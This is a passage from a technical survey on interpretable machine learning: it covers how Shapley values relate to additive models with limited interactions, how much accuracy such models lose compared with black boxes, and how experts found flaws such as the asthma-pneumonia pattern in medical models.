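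Conversely, for any decomposition of a model, we can define v(S) as the sum of the components whose features are all in S. The Shapley-GAM for this value function is the original decomposition, so choosing a value function amounts to choosing how to split the model. With independent features, the observational and interventional value functions both give the functional ANOVA. With dependent features, neither generally follows Hooker's rule. In the example with 80% agreement, the interventional interaction is +0.4 where the features agree and −0.1 where they differ, while Hooker's rule gives +0.1 and −0.4.

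Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, describe the interventional split in terms of partial dependence. A feature's one-variable component is its partial dependence curve minus the average prediction. Its interventional Shapley value is therefore that component plus the feature's share of each interaction it is part of.

### Why plotted Shapley values scatter

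Analysts often plot a feature's Shapley values against its own values, with one dot for each case. For the product with independent features, the dots are at 0.375 and 0.125 when x₁ = 1, and at −0.125 and −0.375 when x₁ = 0. Each pair is centred on the curve's height, which is 0.25 at x₁ = 1 and −0.25 at x₁ = 0, and the vertical spread within each pair comes entirely from the interaction.

In the interventional version, revealing a feature of a first-order model changes only that feature's own term, from its average to f_i(x_i). The change is the same whichever features were revealed earlier, so all the dots lie on the centred curve. In the invented hospital model without interactions, age has a Shapley value of 0.4 for every 85-year-old if the age curve is centred. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses the same simplification to show that computing these values takes polynomial time when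 the features are discrete and independent.

This holds only on the scale where the model is additive. In the earlier logistic example, the log odds start at −4 and each of two risk factors adds 2. If each factor is independently present in half of all cases, a factor that is present has a Shapley value of 1 in log odds, whether or not the other is present. If we explain the probability instead, its Shapley value is 15.5 percentage points when both factors are present and 8.6 when only one is. The dots therefore scatter, even though the model has no interaction in log odds.

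### Explanations with interaction terms

To reduce this mixing, Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which give a number to every set of up to n features. With n = 1 they are ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2 they are the Shapley interaction values that Lundberg and colleagues introduced earlier, and with n = d they are the components of the Shapley-GAM. For every n, the values plus the average prediction add up to the prediction being explained.

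An explanation of order n has to divide any larger interactions among the sets it includes. For n = 2, a three-way term adds half of its value to each of its three pairs and subtracts a sixth from each of its three features. These contributions sum to the whole term, since 3/2 − 3/6 = 1. The general coefficients involve the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins 1, −½, ⅙. Other methods divide the larger interactions differently. The Shapley-Taylor index, for example, gives each pair a third of a three-way term and the single features nothing.

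Bordt and von Luxburg illustrate the effect of increasing n with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar cases in the training data. The classifier used ten personal characteristics to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000. The ordinary Shapley values for age scattered around a general trend. As n increased, the values credited to age alone scattered less, and at n = 10 they were a function of age.

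Larger explanations are harder to read. With ten features, an explanation of order three has 175 numbers for each prediction, and one of order ten has 1,023.

### The recovery theorem

Bordt and von Luxburg's recovery theorem gives conditions under which an explanation returns the parts of an additive model exactly. Suppose the model is a GAM of order n. Its n-Shapley values equal the components of its Shapley-GAM if either

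- the value function is interventional, or
- the value function is observational and the features are independent.

The Shapley-Taylor index and a third method, Faith-Shap, give the same numbers under these conditions. All three methods start with the component f_S and add multiples of components with more than n variables. They differ only in the multiples, which don't matter if those larger components are zero.

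The proof therefore has to show that splitting a model of order n creates no component with more than n variables. Such a model is a sum of functions of at most n variables, so for each function, any set S of more than n features contains at least one feature that the function does not use. If learning this feature leaves the function's expected value unchanged, the terms in the alternating sum cancel in pairs, as they did in the test for interaction order. This condition always holds under the interventional version, because fixing one feature does not change the distribution of the others. It also holds under the observational version when the features are independent.

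Bordt and von Luxburg show that the observational version can fail without independence. Let the model be x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Given x₁, the expected value of x₂ is ρx₁, so the observational curve for x₁ is (1 + ρ)x₁. Adding both curves counts the shared information twice, and the split corrects for this with an interaction of −ρ(x₁ + x₂), which is a component of order two even though the model has order one.

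With a correlation of 0.6, the observational Shapley value of x₁ is 1.3x₁ − 0.3x₂. For x₁ = 1, it is 1.3 if x₂ is 0 and 0.7 if x₂ is 2, while the interventional value is 1 in both cases. The observational value can be nonzero even for a feature that the model does not use. If the model is just x₁, the observational value of x₂ is 0.3x₂. Someone who wants to know which features predict the outcome may find this reasonable, but it is misleading as a description of how the model computes its prediction.

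Ferrere and colleagues (2026) handle dependent features another way, by decomposing the model under Hooker's rule and splitting each component equally among its features. The resulting Shapley values match the observational ones when the features are independent. A first-order model with centred curves already satisfies the rule, so if the decomposition is unique, these Shapley values recover the model's curves even when the features are correlated.

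For models with interactions, the theorem gives the components of the Shapley-GAM, which may differ from the graphs the software plotted. If part of the age effect in an EBM appears in a heat map, the model's 2-Shapley values will move that part into the age curve. For a first-order model, the components and the graphs can differ only by constants, provided the features vary enough to determine the curves.

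### A check with Kernel SHAP

Software usually approximates Shapley values. The widely used Kernel SHAP algorithm samples feature sets S and fits a weighted linear regression to v(S), with one coefficient for each feature. Bordt and von Luxburg tested whether its approximation error would prevent it from recovering the model's parts. They trained a first-order EBM on the Folktables Travel data, which cover 133,549 Californians from a 2016 US census survey, to predict from ten characteristics whether a person's commute took longer than 20 minutes. They then ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings on the model's score.

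They plotted the results for POWPUMA, a code for the area where a person works. The curve has sudden steps, and the Kernel SHAP values for the test cases lie almost exactly on it. They conclude that Shapley values do not depend on the model's behaviour near a case. A smooth local approximation would have blurred the steps.

This check is easier to pass than it looks, because for a first-order model the interventional v(S) is a constant plus one number for each feature in S, which is the form that Kernel SHAP's regression fits. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that Kernel SHAP is then exact once the sampled sets are varied enough to determine the coefficients. The close match confirms that the software works correctly, but gives little information about its accuracy for models with interactions.

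Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that the approximation can be exact for interactions of order two if the algorithm samples in pairs. One method reveals the features in a random order and then in the reverse order. Each feature in an interacting pair comes second in exactly one of the two orders, so it receives the whole interaction in that order and none of it in the other. The average is one half, as the formula requires. This fails for three-way terms because the feature in the middle is never last, so it receives nothing instead of one third. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains the corresponding result for Kernel SHAP by showing that, with paired sampling, it gives the same answer as a regression that also includes all the pairwise terms.

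### What Shapley values hide in high-order models

For a model of order n, the theorem requires an explanation of order n, so it doesn't justify reading ordinary Shapley values as the parts of a random forest or a neural network. Bordt and von Luxburg say they do not claim that Shapley values are an appropriate explanation for every function.

Different models can have the same explanation for a given input. In the coin-toss example, where the output is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, each toss has a Shapley value of 0.25 after two heads, which is half of the interaction. A first-order model that starts at 0.5, adds 0.25 for each head and subtracts 0.25 for each tail gives the same prediction and Shapley values for two heads. The models give different predictions for one head and one tail, but readers cannot tell this from the explanation of two heads.

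A feature's own component and its share of an interaction can also cancel in its Shapley value. Hiabu and colleagues use the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with features that have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the component for x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, although increasing x₁ by one unit from there would lower the output by 0.4. Ranking features by their average absolute Shapley value does not remove this cancellation, because it happens before the averaging. Hiabu and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute values of the component and the interaction shares instead.

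Like a partial dependence plot, the interventional version also evaluates the model on combinations of features that hardly ever occur. Two models that agree on every case that can occur may still have different Shapley values, because they differ on impossible combinations. Hiabu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Slack and colleagues exploited this to hide the importance of protected features. The observational version avoids these combinations, but it can credit a feature with the effect of another feature correlated with it.

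### How many interactions can be estimated?

An analyst could calculate the full Shapley-GAM of a black box instead, but estimating the components that involve many features requires a lot of data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function in ten dimensions, which divides the range of each of the first k features into equal cells and alternates between 0 and 1 from one cell to the next. With uniformly distributed features, the function's only component apart from the constant is a single interaction among all k features, so any other component in the estimate must be an error.

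They estimated each expected prediction from between 100 and 1,000,000 sampled points, and repeated the test on five random datasets. With too few points, spurious lower-order components appeared. For k = 3, these vanished as the sample grew, and the estimate of the three-way interaction became precise. For k = 7, the method reliably detected a high-order interaction but could not measure it precisely with any reasonable number of points. A three-variable component combines eight expected predictions and a seven-variable component combines 128, nearly all of them with sampling errors.

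The same problem appeared with a nearest-neighbour classifier on the Travel data. With 500 points for each expected prediction, the estimates included spurious interactions of orders four and five. With 5,000 points, the estimates were almost the same overall as with all 133,549. The one-variable components were already accurate with 500 points, but some small interactions remained unreliable. One four-way component, for example, was +0.0045 with 500 points and −0.0049 with the full data.

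### InstaSHAP and a test of trust

Enouen and Liu's InstaSHAP method fits a GAM whose components directly provide the Shapley values. It uses the observational version of Shapley values and extends their link with GAMs to correlated features. In each training step, the algorithm draws a case and a random set S of known features. It compares the expected prediction given S with the sum of the GAM's components whose features are all in S. Hiding features this way makes each component reflect the information in its own features, without depending on other components to correct it. Once trained, the model can compute a case's Shapley values in a single pass. On artificial data with ten features, it approximated these values better than FastSHAP, an earlier method that trains a network without the additive structure.

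To test whether Shapley values can be trusted on a given dataset, they also propose training a first-order GAM and checking whether it is as accurate as the black box. For hourly bicycle rentals, a neural network left 6.59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.4% for the first-order GAM and 6.23% for a GAM with low-order interactions. For predicting the main tree species on a plot of land, the network's accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 72.4% for the first-order GAM and 82.2% for the GAM with interactions. Ordinary Shapley values would therefore miss important structure in both datasets, but a GAM with a few interactions could replace the network.

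On photographs of 200 bird species, the gap was much larger. An image network identified 65.0% of the birds correctly, while a GAM that summed separate contributions from small image patches identified 33.2%. Allowing interactions within blocks of three by three patches raised the GAM's accuracy only to 46.8%. Enouen and Liu take this as strong evidence that Shapley values oversimplify how the network recognizes birds, though they acknowledge that a better GAM might close some of the gap.

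Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because two models can be equally accurate and still compute different functions. Bordt and von Luxburg found nearest-neighbour classifiers that were less accurate than a first-order GAM but full of interactions. Such a classifier would pass, although its Shapley values mix many components. Enouen and Liu's alternative is to train the GAM to reproduce the black box's predictions, which tests the additivity of the black box more directly. Even then, if features are correlated, the observational Shapley value of one feature can depend on another. For example, a first-order GAM reproduces x₁ + x₂ perfectly, but with a correlation of 0.6 the observational Shapley value of x₁ still depends on x₂.

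## How much accuracy is lost by limiting the interaction order?

On most tabular datasets, a model made of curves and pairwise terms predicts about as well as a random forest or a boosted-tree ensemble. A first-order model, which has only the curves, loses more accuracy on average, but the loss ranges from nothing to an error rate almost three times as high. Limiting the interaction order can even improve predictions, because it makes the model less sensitive to noise in the training data.

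### Bias and variance

Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and fitting a model to each. For a given case, the expected squared error of the prediction is

bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the average of these predictions and the true expected outcome. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average, and noise is the part of the outcome that no model can predict. Limiting the interaction order adds bias if the true function contains higher-order interactions, but it reduces variance because the model has fewer quantities to estimate.

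Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations. A model with no limit on interaction order can estimate a separate average for each combination. A first-order model has 11 coefficients, and a model with all the pairwise interactions has 56. If every combination is equally common in the data, the noise has a variance of 1, and the model is fitted by least squares, the average variance of the predictions is the number of coefficients divided by the number of cases. Suppose pairwise interactions contribute 0.08 to the variance of the true function and higher-order interactions contribute 0.02. The table gives the expected squared error beyond the noise.

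| Cases | Order one | Order two | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| 20,480 | 0.101 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| 204,800 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

With 2,048 cases, even the first-order model is far more accurate than the unlimited one, although it misses every interaction. With a hundred times as many cases, the unlimited model is the most accurate of the three, because more data reduce variance but leave bias unchanged. Random forests and neural networks share information between similar cases, so they have less variance than a table of separate averages and need fewer cases than the unlimited model in this example to outperform low-order models.

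### Stone's rates of convergence

For continuous features, the statistician Charles Stone worked out how quickly the error can fall as the number of cases, n, grows. As *Some Uniform Limit Results in Additive Regression Model* (2007) recounts, the best possible rate for a general function of d features gets worse as d increases. If the function has m derivatives, its squared error falls in proportion to

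n^(−2m/(2m + d)).

In 1985 Stone showed that an additive function can be estimated at the rate for a single feature, with 1 in place of d, however many features there are. In 1994 he extended the theory to sums of functions of several variables. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric location-scale models* (2023) derives the corresponding rate for a function of interaction order r:

n^(−2m/(2m + r)).

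No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Its exponent depends on the interaction order but not on the total number of features. For functions with two derivatives, the formula implies that reducing the squared error to a tenth requires the following increases in data.

| Interaction order | Times as many cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 56 |
| 10 | 3,162 |

These rates leave out constant factors, which depend on the number of components. Estimating a thousand curves produces more total error than estimating ten, even though both totals shrink at the same rate. The formula also assumes that the true function has order r. If it doesn't, a model of order r approaches the best approximation of that order, and the remaining error is bias.

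How much a higher order increases the estimation error also depends on what "smooth" means. Some theories assume that mixed derivatives, which describe how the slope in one variable changes with the others, are limited in size too. Under this stronger assumption, *Effect-Wise Inference for Smoothing Spline ANOVA on Tensor-Product Sobolev Space* (2026) finds that including more variables in a component increases the error rate by only a logarithmic factor, which it describes as mild. But *Minimax Optimal Rates of Estimation in Functional ANOVA Models with Derivatives* (2017) notes that for a full interaction among d features, the factor involves (log n)^(d−1), which makes the model impractical when d is large. With 10,000 cases, this term is about 9 for two features and about 480 million for ten. The two papers agree about pairs and triples, the orders usually considered in practice.

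Interactions make a model harder to estimate accurately, but data on slopes, meaning how the outcome responds to small changes in the features, can make up for this. According to *Nonparametric Estimation via Partial Derivatives* (2022), if an experiment measures the outcome and its slopes for all but one of the features, the estimate of a model with every interaction can converge as fast as that of an additive model. Most tabular datasets don't include slopes, however.

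### The experiments of 2012 and 2013

In 2012 Lou and colleagues compared first-order models with linear models and random forests on 11 real datasets. They divided each method's error by that of a GAM built from splines, so the spline GAM scores 1.00 and lower is better. Linear models averaged 1.45, the best first-order models 0.95 and random forests 0.84. Moving from linear to first-order models therefore reduced error much more than moving from first-order models to random forests, which also allow interactions.

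The average hides large differences between datasets. The task in the Letter dataset was to tell from measurements of a letter's image whether the letter is in the first half of the alphabet. The best first-order method was wrong 17.2% of the time and the forest 6.2%. On the other five classification datasets, the average scores were much closer, at 0.93 for the first-order method and 0.89 for the forest. The first-order method had a slightly lower error rate than the forest when predicting incomes in census data (14.6% against 14.9%), and it also had a lower error on the concrete and music datasets.

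Lou and colleagues also measured bias and variance on the regression datasets by training each method on ten random samples. Splines had very low variance but sometimes more bias, because they smoothed away real structure. Small trees reduced the bias, while large trees greatly increased the variance. On data about the activity of multi-user computers, boosting with trees of two leaves gave an error of 2.68 and trees of 16 leaves gave 7.07, though both models had order one. Limiting the order therefore doesn't guarantee low variance, since a function of one feature can still fit noise.

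A year later, Lou and colleagues added pairwise terms. This time they set the error of the first-order GAM at 1.00.

| | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.52 | 1.79 |
| First-order GAM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GA2M | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.79 |

On average, pairwise terms closed nearly the whole gap. The GA2M was more accurate than the forest on three of the ten datasets, which Lou and colleagues attribute to its lower variance. Much of the improvement came from two datasets. Pairwise terms cut the error from 17.8% to 8.6% on the Letter data, and from 21.6 to 10.6 on Pole, a telecommunications dataset. Without them, the GA2M's averages would be 0.93 for regression and 0.90 for classification, compared with 0.91 and 0.90 for the forest. Interactions of any order therefore helped less on the other eight datasets.

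These GA2Ms were too large to read in full. They included every possible pair when there were few features, and 1,000 pairs on the five datasets with the most features. Pole's 48 features form 1,128 possible pairs, so its model contained nearly all of them. Even 1,000 randomly chosen pairs reduced the error on Pole to 11.4, as low as the forest's. The results show that functions of order two can be accurate, but not that a model with only ten or twenty heat maps would have been accurate too. Lou and colleagues didn't search for the best number of pairs because it would have taken too much computation.

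### Larger comparisons

Later studies tested newer GAMs against stronger competitors. *GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) compared five kinds of additive model with six standard methods on 12 datasets, mostly at default settings. The EBM was the best interpretable model on all five regression datasets and the best model overall on two of them. On each of the seven classification datasets, the best interpretable model and the best black box differed by at most 0.012 in F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

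They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and described the gaps in regression as very small, with a maximum of 0.019. The largest gap was on bicycle rentals, where the EBM had an error of 0.060 and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, had 0.041. Because both errors are small, even this gap means that the EBM's error was about 46% higher than XGBoost's.

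Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), much the same team, then expanded the study to 20 datasets, half for regression and half for yes-or-no classification. Their paper, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven GAMs with linear models, single decision trees and five black boxes: random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two kinds of neural network. According to *Rethinking GA2Ms*, the GAMs were competitive in accuracy and scored better on interpretability. The interpretability score covered additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity and ease of plotting, which a model can have without people understanding it.

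*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) used far more datasets, 137 for regression and 79 for classification, but compared only interpretable methods, so its results can't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression consistently led the rankings. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data, and the formula may combine any number of variables. Limiting a formula's length can therefore work as well as limiting its interaction order. In classification, no method led consistently, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best.

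*Rethinking GA2Ms* makes the broadest comparison with black boxes. It introduces CoGA2M, which has a curve for every feature and a term for every pair of features. The curves are sums of splines at three levels of detail, with 4, 16 and 64 knots (points where a spline's pieces join), and the pairwise terms use products of such splines. The paper tests CoGA2M on TALENT, a collection of 300 tabular datasets with published results for about 30 other methods.

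CoGA2M placed 11th of 29 in regression and 7th of 32 in both two-class and multi-class classification. The paper describes this as the top third, although the regression rank is just outside it. CoGA2M was at a disadvantage because the researchers used fixed settings for it, while the other methods had been tuned extensively. They also encoded categories as evenly spaced numbers, which imposes an arbitrary order. Ranks don't show how much accuracy is lost, so they also compared each method with an ordinary neural network. On average CoGA2M was slightly better than the network, and the spread of its results resembled that of leading methods such as CatBoost and LightGBM.

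The same researchers also tried interaction orders one and three. Order one did worse on all the datasets they tried. Order three required an extreme amount of computation and brought no significant improvement in initial experiments. This is useful evidence for stopping at pairs, though they report no figures for it. Like the 2013 models, CoGA2M is of limited use to a reader. With 50 features it has 1,225 pairwise terms, so its ranking applies to the function class and not to a model that fits on a few pages.

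Tabular foundation models are newer competitors, trained on many other tables before they are applied to the one at hand. The five black boxes in the study by Kruschel and colleagues included none of these models, so the study's result can't be extended to them.

### Predictions where the training data have a gap

*Rethinking GA2Ms* argues that low-order models should predict better than higher-order ones for combinations of features that are missing from the training data. Suppose a hospital has no records of patients over 80 with both low blood pressure and a fast heart rate, but has many patients with each pair of these characteristics. A GA2M can estimate all its components from those patients, whereas a model with a three-way interaction has no data for the full combination.

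To test this, the researchers created gaps in regression datasets with only numerical features. A search algorithm looked for a connected region inside the data that was hard to predict from the rest. It trained a simple model, based on either nearest neighbours or support vectors, on the cases outside the region, and kept changing the region to make the model's predictions inside it worse. The researchers then used the hardest regions to compare CoGA2M with LightGBM, a boosted-tree program that does well on TALENT.

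They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome, and negative for worse ones. They compared the models on 22 of 40 datasets, excluding those where both models had an R² below 0 in the gap, where both were above 0.9 there, or where neither exceeded 0.5 on the original data.

On the remaining datasets, CoGA2M's R² fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.048 to 0.488. Two datasets contributed more than half of the total difference:

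- On laptop prices, LightGBM's R² fell from 0.65 to −2.36 and CoGA2M's from 0.67 to −0.01. Both ended below 0, so the paper's own rule should have excluded this dataset.
- On the treasury data, LightGBM's R² fell from 0.99 to −0.28, while CoGA2M still reached 0.90.

Without these two, the average difference is 0.10. But CoGA2M's advantage doesn't depend entirely on them, since its accuracy fell less on 18 of the 22 datasets. If both models were equally likely to do better on each dataset, a result at least this favourable to CoGA2M would occur about 0.2% of the time.

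The exclusion of two datasets about computer activity matters more. The researchers left them out because both models had failed on them, but CoGA2M failed far more badly. Its R² in the gap was −111 and −232, compared with −5.7 and −5.5 for LightGBM. An R² of −232 means a squared error 233 times as large as that of always predicting the average. A spline can go far above or below the observed outcomes where it has no data to constrain it, while trees rarely predict values far outside the range in their training data. For someone who needs to avoid disastrous errors, the excluded datasets are at least as informative as the others.

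The test also can't separate the effect of a low order from that of smoothness. CoGA2M has smooth components and a limit on its order, and LightGBM has neither. Comparing CoGA2M with a smooth model of unlimited order, or with a GA2M built from trees, would help show which property is responsible for any difference in accuracy.

### More interaction does not always mean more accuracy

The largest interaction in a model says little about how much the model relies on interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore define an average degree of interaction. They split a model into the components of its Shapley-GAM, using the interventional value function, and compute

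E[Σ |S| · |f_S(x_S)|] / E[Σ |f_S(x_S)|],

where |S| is the number of variables in a component and E is the average over the data. Each component's order thus counts in proportion to its typical size.

Excluding the constant, a first-order model has an average degree of 1. The function that is 1 when two fair coin tosses match has an average degree of 2, because the interaction is its only component besides the constant. For the product x₁x₂, with each feature independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, both single-feature curves and the interaction have an absolute value of 0.25 at every input, so the average degree is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.33.

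Bordt and von Luxburg calculated this number for a first-order EBM, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four datasets. The EBM was fairly accurate on all four, but some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the EBM.

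This classifier has many interactions because it measures similarity by adding every feature's contribution to the distance between two cases. Whether a change in age brings a different case into the nearest group therefore depends on all the other features. The procedure doesn't ensure that these interactions match real ones in the data, and they can simply add variance.

The same classifier also shows that a high interaction order doesn't always make a prediction hard to explain. As Bordt and von Luxburg point out, one can describe the procedure in a sentence and show a user the few cases behind a prediction. But the user can't draw the classifier as a small set of curves.

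### When are pairs not enough?

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) compared black boxes with additive models of orders one and two on six datasets. The additive models included NODE-GAM and NODE-GA2M, which Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg introduced in 2022 by restricting each component of a neural version of a tree ensemble to one or two features. The table gives the best result in each group for four of the datasets. For Housing and Year it shows errors, so lower is better. For Income and Credit it shows the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better.

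| | Housing | Year | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order-one model | 0.558 | 85.09 | 0.927 | 0.982 |
| Best order-two model | 0.476 | 79.01 | 0.928 | 0.986 |
| Neural Additive Experts | 0.451 | 78.66 | 0.927 | 0.982 |
| Best black box | 0.443 | 76.21 | 0.928 | 0.981 |

For Income and Credit, single-variable curves were enough to roughly match the best black box. For Housing, the best first-order model had an error 26% above that of the best black box, and adding pairwise interactions reduced the gap to 7%. For Year, the gap fell from 12% to 4%. The remaining gaps may come from interactions among three or more variables, or from differences in how well each method fits the terms it has.

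Neural Additive Experts, the method that Xiong and colleagues propose, has no fixed limit on its order. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, and each expert draws its own curve. The feature's contribution is a weighted average of these curves:

o_i = Σ_k r_ik · g_ik(x_i).

Here g_ik is the k-th expert for feature i, and r_ik is its weight, which a part of the model called the gate computes from all the features. In an artificial example, the outcome followed x₁ − ½ + sin(4πx₁) when a second feature was 1, and x₁ − ½ − sin(4πx₁) when it was −1. The two waves cancel on average, so a first-order neural model learned almost a straight line. The new model recovered both waves because its gate could use the second feature to switch between experts.

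A user can control how far the model departs from additivity by adjusting a training penalty on the differences between a feature's experts. If the penalty is very strong, the experts all learn the same curve, so their weights make no difference and the result is a first-order GAM. With a weaker penalty, a graph can show the highest and lowest expert outputs at each value of the feature, which are the limits of its contribution.

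Xiong and colleagues class the method with first-order models because an explanation needs only one contribution per feature. But the graphs show only the range of each contribution. Finding the exact contribution for one person requires the gate, which depends on every feature. The accuracy in the table is therefore that of a model that lacks the main advantage of a first-order GAM.

Enouen and Liu introduced sparse interaction additive networks in 2022, which use a fixed list of components but allow some to have more than two variables. They later cited this method and NODE-GAM as evidence that orders one and two are often enough for leading accuracy on tabular data. Allowing a few triples makes most sense when a GA2M is still clearly less accurate than a black box and there are enough data to estimate larger terms. A triple may also reflect a known mechanism. For example, if a machine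 overheats only when its load, speed and outside temperature are all high, no sum of pairwise terms can reproduce that pattern exactly.

### Parity and pixels

Low-order models fail completely on parity. Suppose k fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows all but one of the tosses still has only a 50% chance of guessing the outcome, because the unknown toss is equally likely to make the number of heads odd or even. The outcome is therefore uncorrelated with every function of fewer than k tosses, and the best model of order k − 1 under squared error always predicts 0.5. With three coins, every curve and heat map of a GA2M would be flat. The checkerboard that Bordt and von Luxburg used to test their estimates has the same structure.

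Removing the limit on interaction order doesn't guarantee that a model will learn parity. Twenty coin tosses have more than a million possible combinations, and changing any one toss switches the number of heads between even and odd. If a combination is missing from the training data but all those that differ from it in one toss are present, a nearest-neighbour classifier will get it wrong. Computers use parity bits to detect errors in stored data, but exact parity among many variables is rare in the tables that analysts usually model.

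Images are a more important exception. A column such as age means the same thing in every row of a table, but the same pixel may show a beak in one photograph and sky in another. In a first-order model, the effect of a pixel's brightness does not depend on the surrounding pixels, but shapes consist of relations between neighbouring pixels.

The additive models in Enouen and Liu's bird experiment had an easier task because they used image patches instead of single pixels. They were still much less accurate than the unrestricted network, even when they had to identify only each bird's family, out of 37. The unrestricted network was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the model without interactions between patches. Allowing interactions within blocks of two by two patches raised the additive model's accuracy to 66.3%, but blocks of three by three reached only 66.8%. Since the larger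 blocks hardly helped, Enouen and Liu suggest that the network relies on relations between distant parts of the image or on interactions among even more patches.

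## What have experts found and repaired by reading such models?

Experts who read the graphs of low-order models have found missing-value codes, unexplained jumps in risk, and illnesses that seem to protect patients because doctors treat people who have them more aggressively. Experts can repair these patterns by changing a curve, but the graph doesn't show them what the correct curve is. The medical studies of these repairs evaluated predictions on past cases and did not measure whether patients fared better.

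### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when a project on cost-effective health care trained several kinds of models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

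Another method in the project learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to hospital and often into intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably also notice breathing problems and seek help sooner. A hospital that used the pattern to decide admissions could send home patients who badly needed care.

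The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without asthmatics, but they could not find out what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression, in which a person could change the negative weight for asthma to zero or a positive number.

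Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They used cross-validation to select 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 features, so the model had 56 terms, one for each feature and each selected pair. The table shows the model's AUC and the results of a second study, on hospital readmission.

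| | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| First-order GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The pneumonia test set contained roughly 470 deaths, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01. The differences between methods are more reliable than that because all the methods were tested on the same patients. Still, the results support the claim that the GA2M lost no accuracy more strongly than the claim that it was the best method.

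The GA2M had also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, but this time the pattern was visible in a single graph. An expert could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. The AUC could not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so including the pattern raised a model's score. But Caruana points out that an insurer should keep the pattern if it wants to predict how many patients will survive under existing care.

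### Other patterns in the pneumonia graphs

The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, and recommended investigating further before removing or editing the terms. The researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern, so their worry about undiscovered problems was reasonable.

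On the curve for heart rate, risk was high for very slow and very fast rates but constant between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers checked the records and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The rate was 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because the dataset used 0 for every rate that was normal or not measured. If a hospital entered a new patient's actual rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve with no data behind it.

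The age curve was flat up to 50, rose slowly until 66 and then rose faster, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The error bars were fairly narrow around 67, so that jump may be real. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at about 65 may have changed people's activity, health insurance or willingness to seek care early. The jump at 86 could mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it could be an artefact. Risk appeared to fall after age 100, but very few patients were that old and the error bars were wide.

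Some of this detail improved the predictions. For the original logistic regression, medical experts had divided age into ten ranges and had also split other continuous features into ranges. A GA2M restricted to these ranges lost about 0.01 of AUC, which is most of its lead over logistic regression. This result supports the finer shapes as a whole, but not any particular jump.

In slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human decisions or policies. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* explains how such decisions can harm patients. If doctors start a treatment at a memorable round number instead of the value that minimizes risk, patients whose measurements fall between the two face an avoidable danger. A step in a curve may therefore be a reason to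 change medical practice as well as the model.

### A model with 4,456 terms

In the second study, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. They trained a GA2M on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. The model had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read through, so they explained its predictions for three patients. For each patient, they sorted the terms by how much each one raised that patient's risk.

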